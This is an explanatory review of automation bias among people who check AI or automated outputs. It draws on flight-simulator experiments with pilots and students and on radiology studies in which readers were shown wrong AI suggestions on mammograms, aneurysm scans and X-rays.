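# Automation bias in people who oversee AI outputs

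## What automation bias is and why it matters for people who check AI

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. The term comes from research on pilots in highly automated cockpits, but the behaviour also occurs in more routine checking. In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, both on their own and with an AI program's estimate to consider. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses this experiment as a test case. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts replaced their own independent assessment with the AI's figure. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times.

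An overseer is a person whose task is to check an AI system's outputs or actions and stop the bad ones. In some settings, this person is called a "reviewer" or "auditor". An overseer who acts on a wrong output commits an error of commission, as when a doctor prescribes a drug that the software should not have recommended. An overseer who misses a problem because the system did not flag it makes an error of omission, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared. Lyell and colleagues (2017) found both kinds of error in an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated system. On the simpler tasks, wrong software advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with prescribing without advice.

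In a related problem, automation complacency, people monitor a system that is usually right less closely and miss its failures. A complacent overseer may have no opinion about an output because they never really looked at it.

### Catches, misses and false rejections

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and one overseer accepts or rejects each. The counts below are invented and assume the overseer judges 80% of the correct outputs and 80% of the wrong ones correctly.

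| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (950) | 760: appropriate reliance | 190: under-reliance |
| AI wrong (50) | 10: over-reliance | 40: appropriate reliance |

The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that the overseer rejects, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct or harmless outputs that the overseer rejects, here 190 out of 950, or 20%. Prevalence is the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong or harmful, here 5%.

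Overall accuracy is a poor measure of automation bias. A second overseer who accepts everything without reading it makes the right call on 950 items, compared with 800 for the first, but catches no errors. Error rates also depend on which cases are counted. The pathologists' 38 bad switches are about 7% of their 560 estimates, but those estimates include cases in which the AI was right. The share of AI errors that they missed could therefore be considerably higher than 7%.

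Errors of omission fit the same table if the absence of a flag counts as an output. A monitoring system that doesn't flag an item has in effect classed it as harmless, and the error of a person who accepts that classification belongs in the bottom left cell. Overseers who see only flagged items cannot catch these errors.

### Why people go along with the machine

One explanation for automation bias is that people are saving effort. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues, who did much of the early cockpit research, held that people use the automated cue as a shortcut instead of searching for information and weighing it. Psychologists use the term "cognitive miser" for someone who gives a decision only as much thought as it seems to need. On this view, overseers may accept the answer on the screen because checking it takes work, even if they don't think highly of the machine.

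Another explanation for automation bias is that people trust the machine as an authority with better judgement than their own. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) asked participants to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would do at the same task, and most expected the aid to do much better. The researchers also told participants that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had, but explaining why the aid might err still raised people's trust in it.

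The two accounts may apply to different situations. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found only a weak link between belief in the superiority of computers and errors of commission. In their earlier work, where all the relevant data was easy to get, the same belief strongly predicted compliance with advice that the data contradicted. They concluded that effort and vigilance matter more as information gets harder to obtain. If so, belief in the superiority of computers does the most harm when people can easily see the evidence against the advice.

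Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treated attention as central. In the studies they reviewed, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. They argued that automation bias depends partly on the same process. A person can look at an instrument that contradicts the automation and fail to take in what it shows. The experiments available to them could not establish whether people who follow bad advice discount the contrary evidence or never properly absorb it. They also found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and reported that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Competing tasks do not fully explain automation bias, though, because Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review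 found it in people who had only one task, such as reading a scan or an electrocardiogram.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they regard as negligence, a person follows the system's output, or its silence, without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the person has looked at that evidence and follows the system anyway. They regard this as deference, which means treating a judgement as more credible than one's own because of where it comes from.

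Information counts as "accessible" here if someone with the expertise of the role could recognise it as contradictory, and if workload or bad design doesn't put it beyond practical reach. The paper therefore doesn't call it automation bias when analysts approve AI-generated military targets within seconds of seeing them, if the analysts had no time to verify anything. It calls that misuse of the system. This seems right as a matter of blame, but the distinction doesn't affect how many wrong outputs get through.

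A sceptic can doubt that the strong form exists, arguing that the pathologists who switched were unsure of themselves and sensibly deferred to a program that had served them well. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence, so their data cannot rule this out. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust is a mismatch between how much a person relies on a system and what the system can do, regardless of the person's self-confidence. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with irregular but legitimate income to be creditworthy. The scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent gig workers but defers anyway because the system has usually done well. The officer's self-doubt does not excuse the decision, because the officer had a specific reason to distrust this score.

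The example works, but the suggestion that outcomes reveal miscalibrated trust is weaker, because anyone who follows a good but imperfect aid will sometimes end up wrong. The stronger evidence against the pathologists is that they made 38 harmful switches and only 29 helpful ones, which suggests that on the whole they deferred to the aid at the wrong times.

Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found cleaner evidence in a game where participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, received advice, and then chose whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. In a more serious case, US Patriot missile batteries fired on a British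 and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. According to Cummings (2004), the operators went along with the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect.

People sometimes defer to software for reasons other than trust. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many respondents did not consider software that predicts reoffending especially reliable, but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. An overseer who approves an output for that reason gets the same entry in the table as one who trusts the software.

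### When following the AI is reasonable

Deferring to a machine can be rational. Jovchevski and colleagues accept deference where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they cannot verify, or could verify only in an unreasonable amount of time. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a person does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions they will disagree about 230 times, and the aid will be right in about 190 of those cases, or 83%. A person who has no other information and wants as many right answers as possible should therefore defer every time. They will then get 950 answers right instead of 800, and the 50 remaining mistakes would not be evidence of bias.

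In the table's example, 95% of the AI's outputs are right without any check. An overseer who always accepts them leaves that figure unchanged and only adds cost and delay. To improve on it, the overseer has to catch some of the 50 wrong outputs. The AI's track record can't help with this, because it is the same 95% for every item. Only evidence about the particular item can separate the 50 wrong outputs from the 950 right ones, and people under automation bias skip or discount that evidence.

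Overseers should not necessarily trust their own judgment every time they disagree with the AI. The overseer in the table catches 40 wrong outputs but also rejects 190 correct ones, which does more harm than good if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The trade-off is worthwhile if letting a wrong output through does more than 4.75 times the harm of rejecting a correct one (190 divided by 40). The real ratio could be far higher when the output is an irreversible action and a rejection only leads to a second look.

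### The loss of practice

Overseers need skill to judge an individual output, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that good automation erodes this skill. She was writing mainly about industrial process control. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave people to monitor the machine and do the parts that could not be automated. But manual skill and ready knowledge of how a process behaves both decay without use. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work demands more skill than usual. Operators who had once run a plant by hand could rely on that experience for a while, but their successors would never have had it.

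She also thought that checking was itself difficult. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, it is unclear on what basis a human is supposed to declare one of them wrong. People are also bad at watching a display on which almost nothing happens, even when they are well motivated. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

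This claim rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it applies less to an overseer who still does a fair amount of the work without the system. It implies that the share of errors an overseer catches in the month a system is introduced may not hold two years later.

### What the recent reviews conclude

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies published in journals between January 2015 and April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. One study of 9,000 people accounts for nearly half of that total, and many of the others are small. Eleven of the studies were in healthcare. Romeo and Conti name trust and task complexity as the main factors behind automation bias, and professional experience as the most consistent protection against it. Experts follow wrong advice less often but still sometimes follow it, which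 is a milder conclusion than Parasuraman and Manzey's but compatible with it.

Explanations of the AI's output helped less than their designers hoped. People often treated having an explanation as a reason to trust the output, and complicated explanations added to the mental load. Putting more effort into verification did help. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing in a study of 199 people choosing ingredient substitutions. Cognitive forcing procedures make people think for themselves, for example by having them record their own answer before they see the AI's. This reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked it less.

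Three of the studies found no automation bias. In experiments on teachers' employment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people followed an algorithm's advice selectively, when it matched stereotypes they already held. Studies of 124 police officers and of 114 participants making mental health diagnoses also pointed to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what agrees with one's existing views. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain why radiologists in another experiment relied on AI advice they had rated as poor. Both patterns may well be real, and an overseer who accepts only outputs that match their views will still miss the errors in those outputs.

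The review has limits that affect how much to rely on it. It left out preprints and conference papers, where much of the research on human–computer interaction appears, and by its own account its search terms missed relevant studies. The studies most often measured agreement with incorrect recommendations, which covers only the bottom row of the table, so a person can do well on this measure by rejecting every recommendation.

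The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, cites several of the same earlier reviews alongside philosophical work on personal autonomy. The European Union's AI Act mandates human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it also requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. There is limited evidence that awareness helps. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had 93 people select job candidates with an AI dashboard, and those who learned that the system could err checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Stressing participants' responsibility for the decision made no significant difference.

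## Flight simulator experiments on monitoring and following automated aids

Later reviews of complacency and automation bias rely heavily on a few simulated-flight experiments from the 1990s. In a simulator, researchers can choose when the automation fails and make sure evidence of the failure is visible, so they can more easily tell whether participants missed it because they didn't check or because they lacked information.

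### Steady automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and participants had to notice when it missed one. The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants reliability stayed constant, either low or high, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

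After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those monitoring one with varying reliability. A plausible explanation is that people decide how much watching a consistent routine needs, and their attention then drifts to their manual tasks. When the routine's performance keeps changing, they have a reason to keep checking it. The constant conditions included both low and high reliability, so consistency seems to matter separately from how good the automation is.

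The effect disappeared when system monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. This suggests that the failures were easy enough to see and that people had missed them because other tasks competed for their attention. Each look at the system display takes time away from tracking a moving target, but a person with no other task has little reason to look away from the display. The sessions lasted only half an hour, though, so the result doesn't contradict Bainbridge's point about uneventful displays.

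A single missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone with several tasks should check a system that rarely fails less often, and will sometimes miss something as a result. But this doesn't easily explain why keeping the automation's reliability constant lowered detection. If people were simply dividing their attention in proportion to the risk, a consistently unreliable routine should have kept them alert.

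### The false engine fire

Earlier experiments studied failures that volunteers missed. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied professionals and added false instructions. The participants were "glass-cockpit" pilots, who fly aircraft with computer displays in place of most of the traditional dials. They flew scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

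Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which draws on an interview with Skitka, describes the best-known event from these experiments. Pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The engine-monitoring system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but almost all of them shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

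When these pilots had time to think about it in the questionnaire, they rejected the idea that a fire is so dangerous that a pilot should act on any warning. They therefore broke a rule that they themselves accepted, which makes the result hard to explain as a difference of professional opinion.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. A pilot with such a memory will sincerely report having checked a second indicator, so overseers' own accounts of how they reached a decision are weak evidence of what they looked at.

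The experiment with the false fire message can't show how much of the pilots' behaviour was due to automation, because it had no comparison in which pilots learned of a possible fire some other way. Aviation Today mentions a separate experiment that comes closer to this comparison. In it, 25% of the pilots using traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the condition automatically.

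### Students with and without an aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) directly compared people who had an aid with people who did not. Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, *Automation*, gives the method and results in detail. The participants were 80 undergraduates, half of whom had the aid.

Each student faced a screen with four areas. In the first, the student used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for the aircraft, which required constant attention. The second showed a map on which the aircraft passed coloured markers, and the student had to press a matching button at each. In the third, the student had to watch gauges for readings in the red zone. If the student missed a red reading, the gauge returned to a safe value after ten seconds. The fourth area displayed messages from the automated aid, which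 announced events and gave instructions. The group without the aid received no such messages.

The researchers told the aided students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that all the other instruments were always right. There were 100 events over eight trials. The aid failed to prompt a needed response for six events and gave a directive that conflicted with the instruments for another six.

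The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, or 65%. Nine of the 39 students in that analysis followed all six, and only one followed none. Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six corresponds to 59%.

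These effects are large, but they concern only the 12 events on which the aid failed. The following table gives the average number of correct responses for all 100 events. The last figure in the third row is calculated by subtraction from the others.

| Events | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent when it should have prompted (6) | 3.56 | 5.82 |
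| Aid gave a false directive (6) | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events (100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students did better overall, by about five events in 100, a statistically significant difference. This seems to conflict with the abstract of the 1999 article, which says that the participants without automation outperformed the others, but they did so only on the events that the aid got wrong. On the other 88, the aid helped people respond correctly to about 11 events that they would otherwise have got wrong, which more than offset the six or so errors it caused.

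The aid was therefore worth having if all errors are equally harmful. But if an error on one of the aid's 12 failures does more than about 1.8 times the harm of an ordinary error (11.18 divided by 6.19), students were better off without it. A designer who expects an aid to fail mostly on unusual and dangerous events has reason to worry about it even if it improves average performance.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed most of its false directives. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in the directives it gave, while the students estimated both figures at about 82%. The belief that the aid had taken over the job was a better predictor of errors. Students who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). Those who thought it gave more bad directives made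 fewer errors of both kinds, according to the table of correlations, although Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship. The students answered these questions after the flights, so the correlations can't establish whether the beliefs or the errors came first.

The aid also did not free up attention for the rest of the work. Students who had it were no better at tracking than those who did not, and they rated the experiment as equally difficult and their own effort as equally high. These results do not support the common assumption that people spend the effort they save on something more useful, at least for this task.

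### Did they look at the gauges?

A student who follows a false directive may have overlooked the gauges, or may have seen them and believed the aid instead. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities by presenting both the computer's report and the gauge readings on paper. Seventy students imagined piloting a two-engine plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported that the first engine was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges indicated that the first engine was normal and the second was failing. The students then chose between the engines 18 times, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied and the nearest airport was either close or far away. In one question, for example, the computer was said to be correct 50% of the time and the gauges 80% of the time.

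Most students chose whichever source was more reliable. When the gauges and the computer were equally reliable, students as a group showed no significant preference, averaging 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). This average hides individual differences, as some students leaned consistently towards the computer and others towards the gauges. More closed-minded students followed the computer more often, but the correlation was weak (0.26) and the only significant one among the personality measures, so it could easily be due to chance.

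Skitka concluded that people make commission errors in the simulator because they don't check, which would make these errors a failure of vigilance, much like omission errors. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, this favours the weak form of automation bias over the strong one. Another possible explanation is that people simply prefer action, since the simulator's false directives generally called for an action while the gauges implied doing nothing. In the scenario, both sources recommended an action, and the preference for the computer disappeared.

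The inference is reasonable but indirect. The students were told on the page how reliable each source was, and so how to weigh them, which doesn't happen in a cockpit at the moment of decision. They also had time to think and nothing else to do. Some people in the simulator may still have glanced at a gauge, seen that it disagreed with the aid, and followed the aid anyway. Recording where they looked would have been a better test.

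### Accountability, training and a second crew member

If people err mainly because they fail to check, making them accountable for their performance should help. Experiments testing this had mixed results. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported a benefit among participants who perceived themselves as accountable. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whichever condition they were in.

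The last finding came from analysis after the fact, and a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more. The finding therefore does not show that an organisation can make pilots feel accountable by demanding it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a benefit in a 2000 experiment that held students accountable for accuracy. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites that experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but also notes how little research there is on accountability in work with automated systems. The pilots may have responded differently from the students because professional pilots already expect to answer for their decisions, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. The experiments did not test this explanation.

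Another experiment in Skitka's report tested three other remedies together. It used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, on the same simulated flight task with an aid that failed 12 times. The first remedy was training, which came in three versions. The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's directives against the instruments, and told the other two that they must. To one of those two groups, they also explained omission and commission errors, along with the tendency to over-rely on automated aids and how to avoid it. The second remedy was the word "Verify" next to every directive, which half of the participants saw. The third was working with another crew member.

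Only the explanation of automation bias significantly reduced how often students followed false directives. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six (43%), compared with 3.84 (64%) for those given the ordinary training, which said only that they could verify. Students told that they must verify followed 3.31, which was not reliably fewer than with the ordinary training, and the on-screen reminder had no effect. None of the remedies significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment.

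These results are relevant to the EU's AI Act, which asks providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Explaining the bias helped when the aid gave a false directive, perhaps because a directive could remind people of the warning and silence could not. The finding also qualifies the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Training did not prevent the bias here, since the trained students still followed more than two in five false directives, but a reduction of a third is worth having if it lasts. The researchers tested people directly after the training, so whether the reduction lasts is unknown.

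More surprisingly, there was no significant difference between pairs and people working alone in either kind of error. The average omission rate was about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. An improvement of that size should have been easy to detect with 48 pairs and 48 people working alone. In their journal article, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick conclude that pairs and individuals were equally likely to err.

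Social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share a task, may explain part of this. Skitka cites earlier work in which people in three-person groups made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. But the design of Skitka's experiment also limited how much the second person could contribute. The "co-pilot" had to solve 75 multiplication problems while monitoring, and the "pilot" made all the button presses. Both watched the same display and saw the same messages from the aid, so the experiment didn't test what a second person would catch by checking separately. A parallel study with professional pilots at NASA also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it didn't compare them with pilots working alone.

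### From the simulator to real work

The students took part for course credit and had little to lose by being wrong, which may have made them careless. Their error rates are a poor guide to those of trained staff. The false engine fire is the best evidence that this behavior is not limited to novices, because the pilots were experienced and had just reviewed the relevant indicators. However, a single dramatic event cannot establish a general error rate for professionals.

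Failures were also far more common than in real flight. In the 1999 experiment, the aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise needed enough malfunctions to measure detection within half-hour sessions. Frequent failures should make people more suspicious, so omission rates could well be higher with equipment that fails once a year, although there would be far fewer failures to miss. The experiments can't show how these two effects balance out over months of use.

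The main results with students have held up within the same research programme. In the second experiment, students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 false directives out of six, compared with 3.92 in the first. This suggests the measurement is reliable, but both experiments used the same software, similar students and overlapping researchers. The evidence for the remedies is weaker. The evidence that training helps comes from one experiment with about 32 crews in each training group, and accountability imposed by the researchers did not help pilots as it had helped students.

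The aids were also much simpler than current AI systems. They issued short directives about a few kinds of event, and participants could check each one by glancing at a gauge or map that they knew was never wrong. Someone checking an AI system's diagnosis or program code seldom has a perfect instrument to consult and may need minutes or hours to find an error. The AI may also give persuasive reasons, which these aids did not. The exact percentages therefore don't transfer to such work, but people who skip a one-second check seem unlikely to be more thorough when the check takes an hour.

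## Radiologists shown wrong suggestions on mammograms

Unlike the students in the flight simulator, radiologists reading a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, have no infallible gauge to consult. Cancers can be faint, healthy tissue can look suspicious, and radiologists can check an AI system's reading only by reading the image themselves.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists' readings of mammograms. The experiment quickly became a standard reference. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, cites it as evidence that even the most experienced readers show automation bias. Later studies have used a similar design and added comparisons that it lacked.

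### Fifty mammograms, twelve wrong categories

The 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a scale that sorts findings by how likely they are to be cancer. Category 1 means there is nothing to report, and category 2 means a benign finding. Category 3 is probably benign and usually leads to an early follow-up scan, while category 4 is suspicious enough to consider a biopsy, so a difference of one step can decide whether a woman has one. Category 5 is highly suggestive of cancer.

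Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The researchers simulated the system and controlled when it erred. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The next 40 included 12 wrong suggestions. The table shows the average share of mammograms that each group categorized correctly. It also gives each group's size and mammography experience, as reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

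| Readers | Average experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced readers gave the correct category for two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and very experienced readers did so for five or six.

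All three groups of readers departed from correct suggestions about one time in five, but experience changed how often they corrected wrong ones. Inexperienced readers gave a wrong rating after 20.3% of correct suggestions and a correct rating after 19.8% of wrong ones, so their checking added almost no information about which suggestions to reject.

If the percentages for right suggestions hold for the 28 in the main set that were right, the inexperienced readers rated about 62% of those 40 mammograms correctly, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%. Review by the two less experienced groups therefore made the results worse than the suggestions alone, at least on a measure that counts a near miss the same as a gross error.

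Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. They also gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of 10 and their own ability two out of 10. These ratings are understandable, since they had five months of practice and had seen 10 correct suggestions in a row.

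### What the experiment leaves open

The radiologists never read the mammograms without AI, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged. The 60-point fall among inexperienced readers is therefore the difference between their scores on two different sets of mammograms. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder, readers would have done worse on them anyway. The right suggestions also probably raised scores on the others. Difficulty seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, but nobody can tell from these data how much worse readers did with wrong suggestions than they would have done without AI.

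Simulating the AI let the researchers choose exactly when it would be wrong. A real system's mistakes may cluster on ambiguous images that human readers also find difficult, or on images that any competent reader would get right. The simulated errors may have been easier or harder to notice than either kind of real mistake.

The 30% error rate is also high for a system that a hospital would buy. As with the flight aids, people might catch a smaller share of errors from a system that rarely fails. On the other hand, no patient's treatment depended on these ratings, and the same radiologists might take more care in a clinic. Cancer is also much rarer in screening than in most test sets, and this rarity itself affects detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI does not yet establish how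 large or lasting the effect is.

### Comparing readers with themselves

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison between reading with and without AI, though for a different task. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst, on 20 MRI scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program and once without. Half of the scans had at least one false AI finding, most often a harmless loop in a vessel. The researchers first showed the readers five correct AI findings to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

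Three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience rated the falsely marked vessels as certainly free of aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI 9 times without AI and 21 times with it. Three board-certified radiologists gave 18 "certainly absent" ratings without AI and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Three specialist neuroradiologists gave 19 both times.

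The residents also gained the most. Their sensitivity, the share of aneurysms they found, rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

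The researchers chose scans on which the AI had found something, so the results provide little evidence about aneurysms that the AI misses. Many of the readers assumed that the AI's makers had tuned it to miss very little, and worried little about missed aneurysms. Two said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it, so they, like the Canadian judges and lawyers, could defer to the AI without trusting it.

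Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recorded judgements before and after AI feedback in a single sitting. The participants were 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each judged whether three examinations of the hand or arm, chosen at random from a pool of 21, showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations.

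When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, the students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and the radiographers' by 14.7. Although the AI was not much more accurate than chance, both groups did better overall with it, the students by 4.4 points and the radiographers by 7.5.

These figures are uncertain because the students made only 53 final judgements on examinations that the AI got wrong, accuracy varied widely between examinations, and the researchers did not report a significance test for either fall. Forty of the 94 participants also took part on a mobile phone, which is poorly suited to finding fractures.

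The study illustrates why a baseline matters. Before any feedback, participants were right on 62.3% of the examinations that the AI got wrong and 49.2% of those it got right. Afterwards, the figures were 57.5% and 62.6%. The final figures differ by only five points, but the AI's influence was 18 points, because participants had started out 13 points more accurate on the examinations it got wrong. The mammography experiment had no baseline, which could have distorted its result in either direction.

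*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the Radiological Society of North America's press release on the mammography experiment, suggests showing users the system's confidence and teaching them how it reasons. The radiography study casts doubt on both of these popular safeguards. In that study, one wrong diagnosis came with 99.3% confidence. The heatmaps, which are meant to show the AI's reasoning, lowered accuracy on examinations with an abnormality from 65.9% to 57.6%. Showing the AI's diagnosis then raised it to 72.4%.

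Inexperienced readers do not always follow an AI closely. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), 10 residents with three to 12 months of breast imaging experience rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they reconsidered each one while seeing their own first rating and the output of a real AI program. They changed only 9.7% of their 2,230 ratings. Of the breasts that experts had placed in BI-RADS category 4 or 5, the share that the residents also placed there rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. No group reread the images without AI, so part of that gain may have come from looking twice. Seeing their own earlier ratings, as in some forms of cognitive forcing, may have made the residents less ready to defer to the AI.

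### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

In the mammography experiment, every image came with a suggestion. Screening software more often marks only suspicious areas, so its most dangerous error is leaving a cancer unmarked.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wrong AI suggestions on 10 readers from the British national screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI program, while cameras tracked their eyes. The program had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue as suspicious in another 14. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about 10 cancers found) to 39% with it (five or six).

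False marks raised the readers' median specificity on those 14 cases from 21% to 39%, the opposite of the effect in the aneurysm study. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists' scepticism towards AI marks is reasonably well calibrated. That is generous, because at 39% specificity a typical reader still recalled about six in 10 of these healthy women for further tests.

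The readers may have been following the AI on the healthy women too, rather than being sceptical of it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. The AI displayed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Readers could easily have taken scores that low as reassurance, in which case following the AI happened to help them.

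Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. They all read without AI first, so the design cannot fully separate the effects of the AI and the order. A general reluctance would also have lowered detection of the cancers that the AI marked correctly, whereas automation bias should not have.

The eye-tracking data are consistent with readers searching slightly less thoroughly when they had AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. But a 6% drop looks too small to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and taken the absence of a mark as evidence that it was harmless, which would be the strong form of automation bias. The eye-tracking rate is an average over the whole case, so it can't show whether they looked at the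 tumour.

AI can also direct attention well. In an experiment described by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, 12 radiologists read 150 screening mammograms. With AI, they looked longer at the areas with lesions and were somewhat better at distinguishing cancers from healthy cases by one overall measure, but their sensitivity and specificity did not change.

### What experience protects against

Less experienced people deferred more to the AI in the mammography, aneurysm and radiography studies. In the radiography study, students said that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. However, the mammography experiment included only five experts, and the aneurysm study only three.

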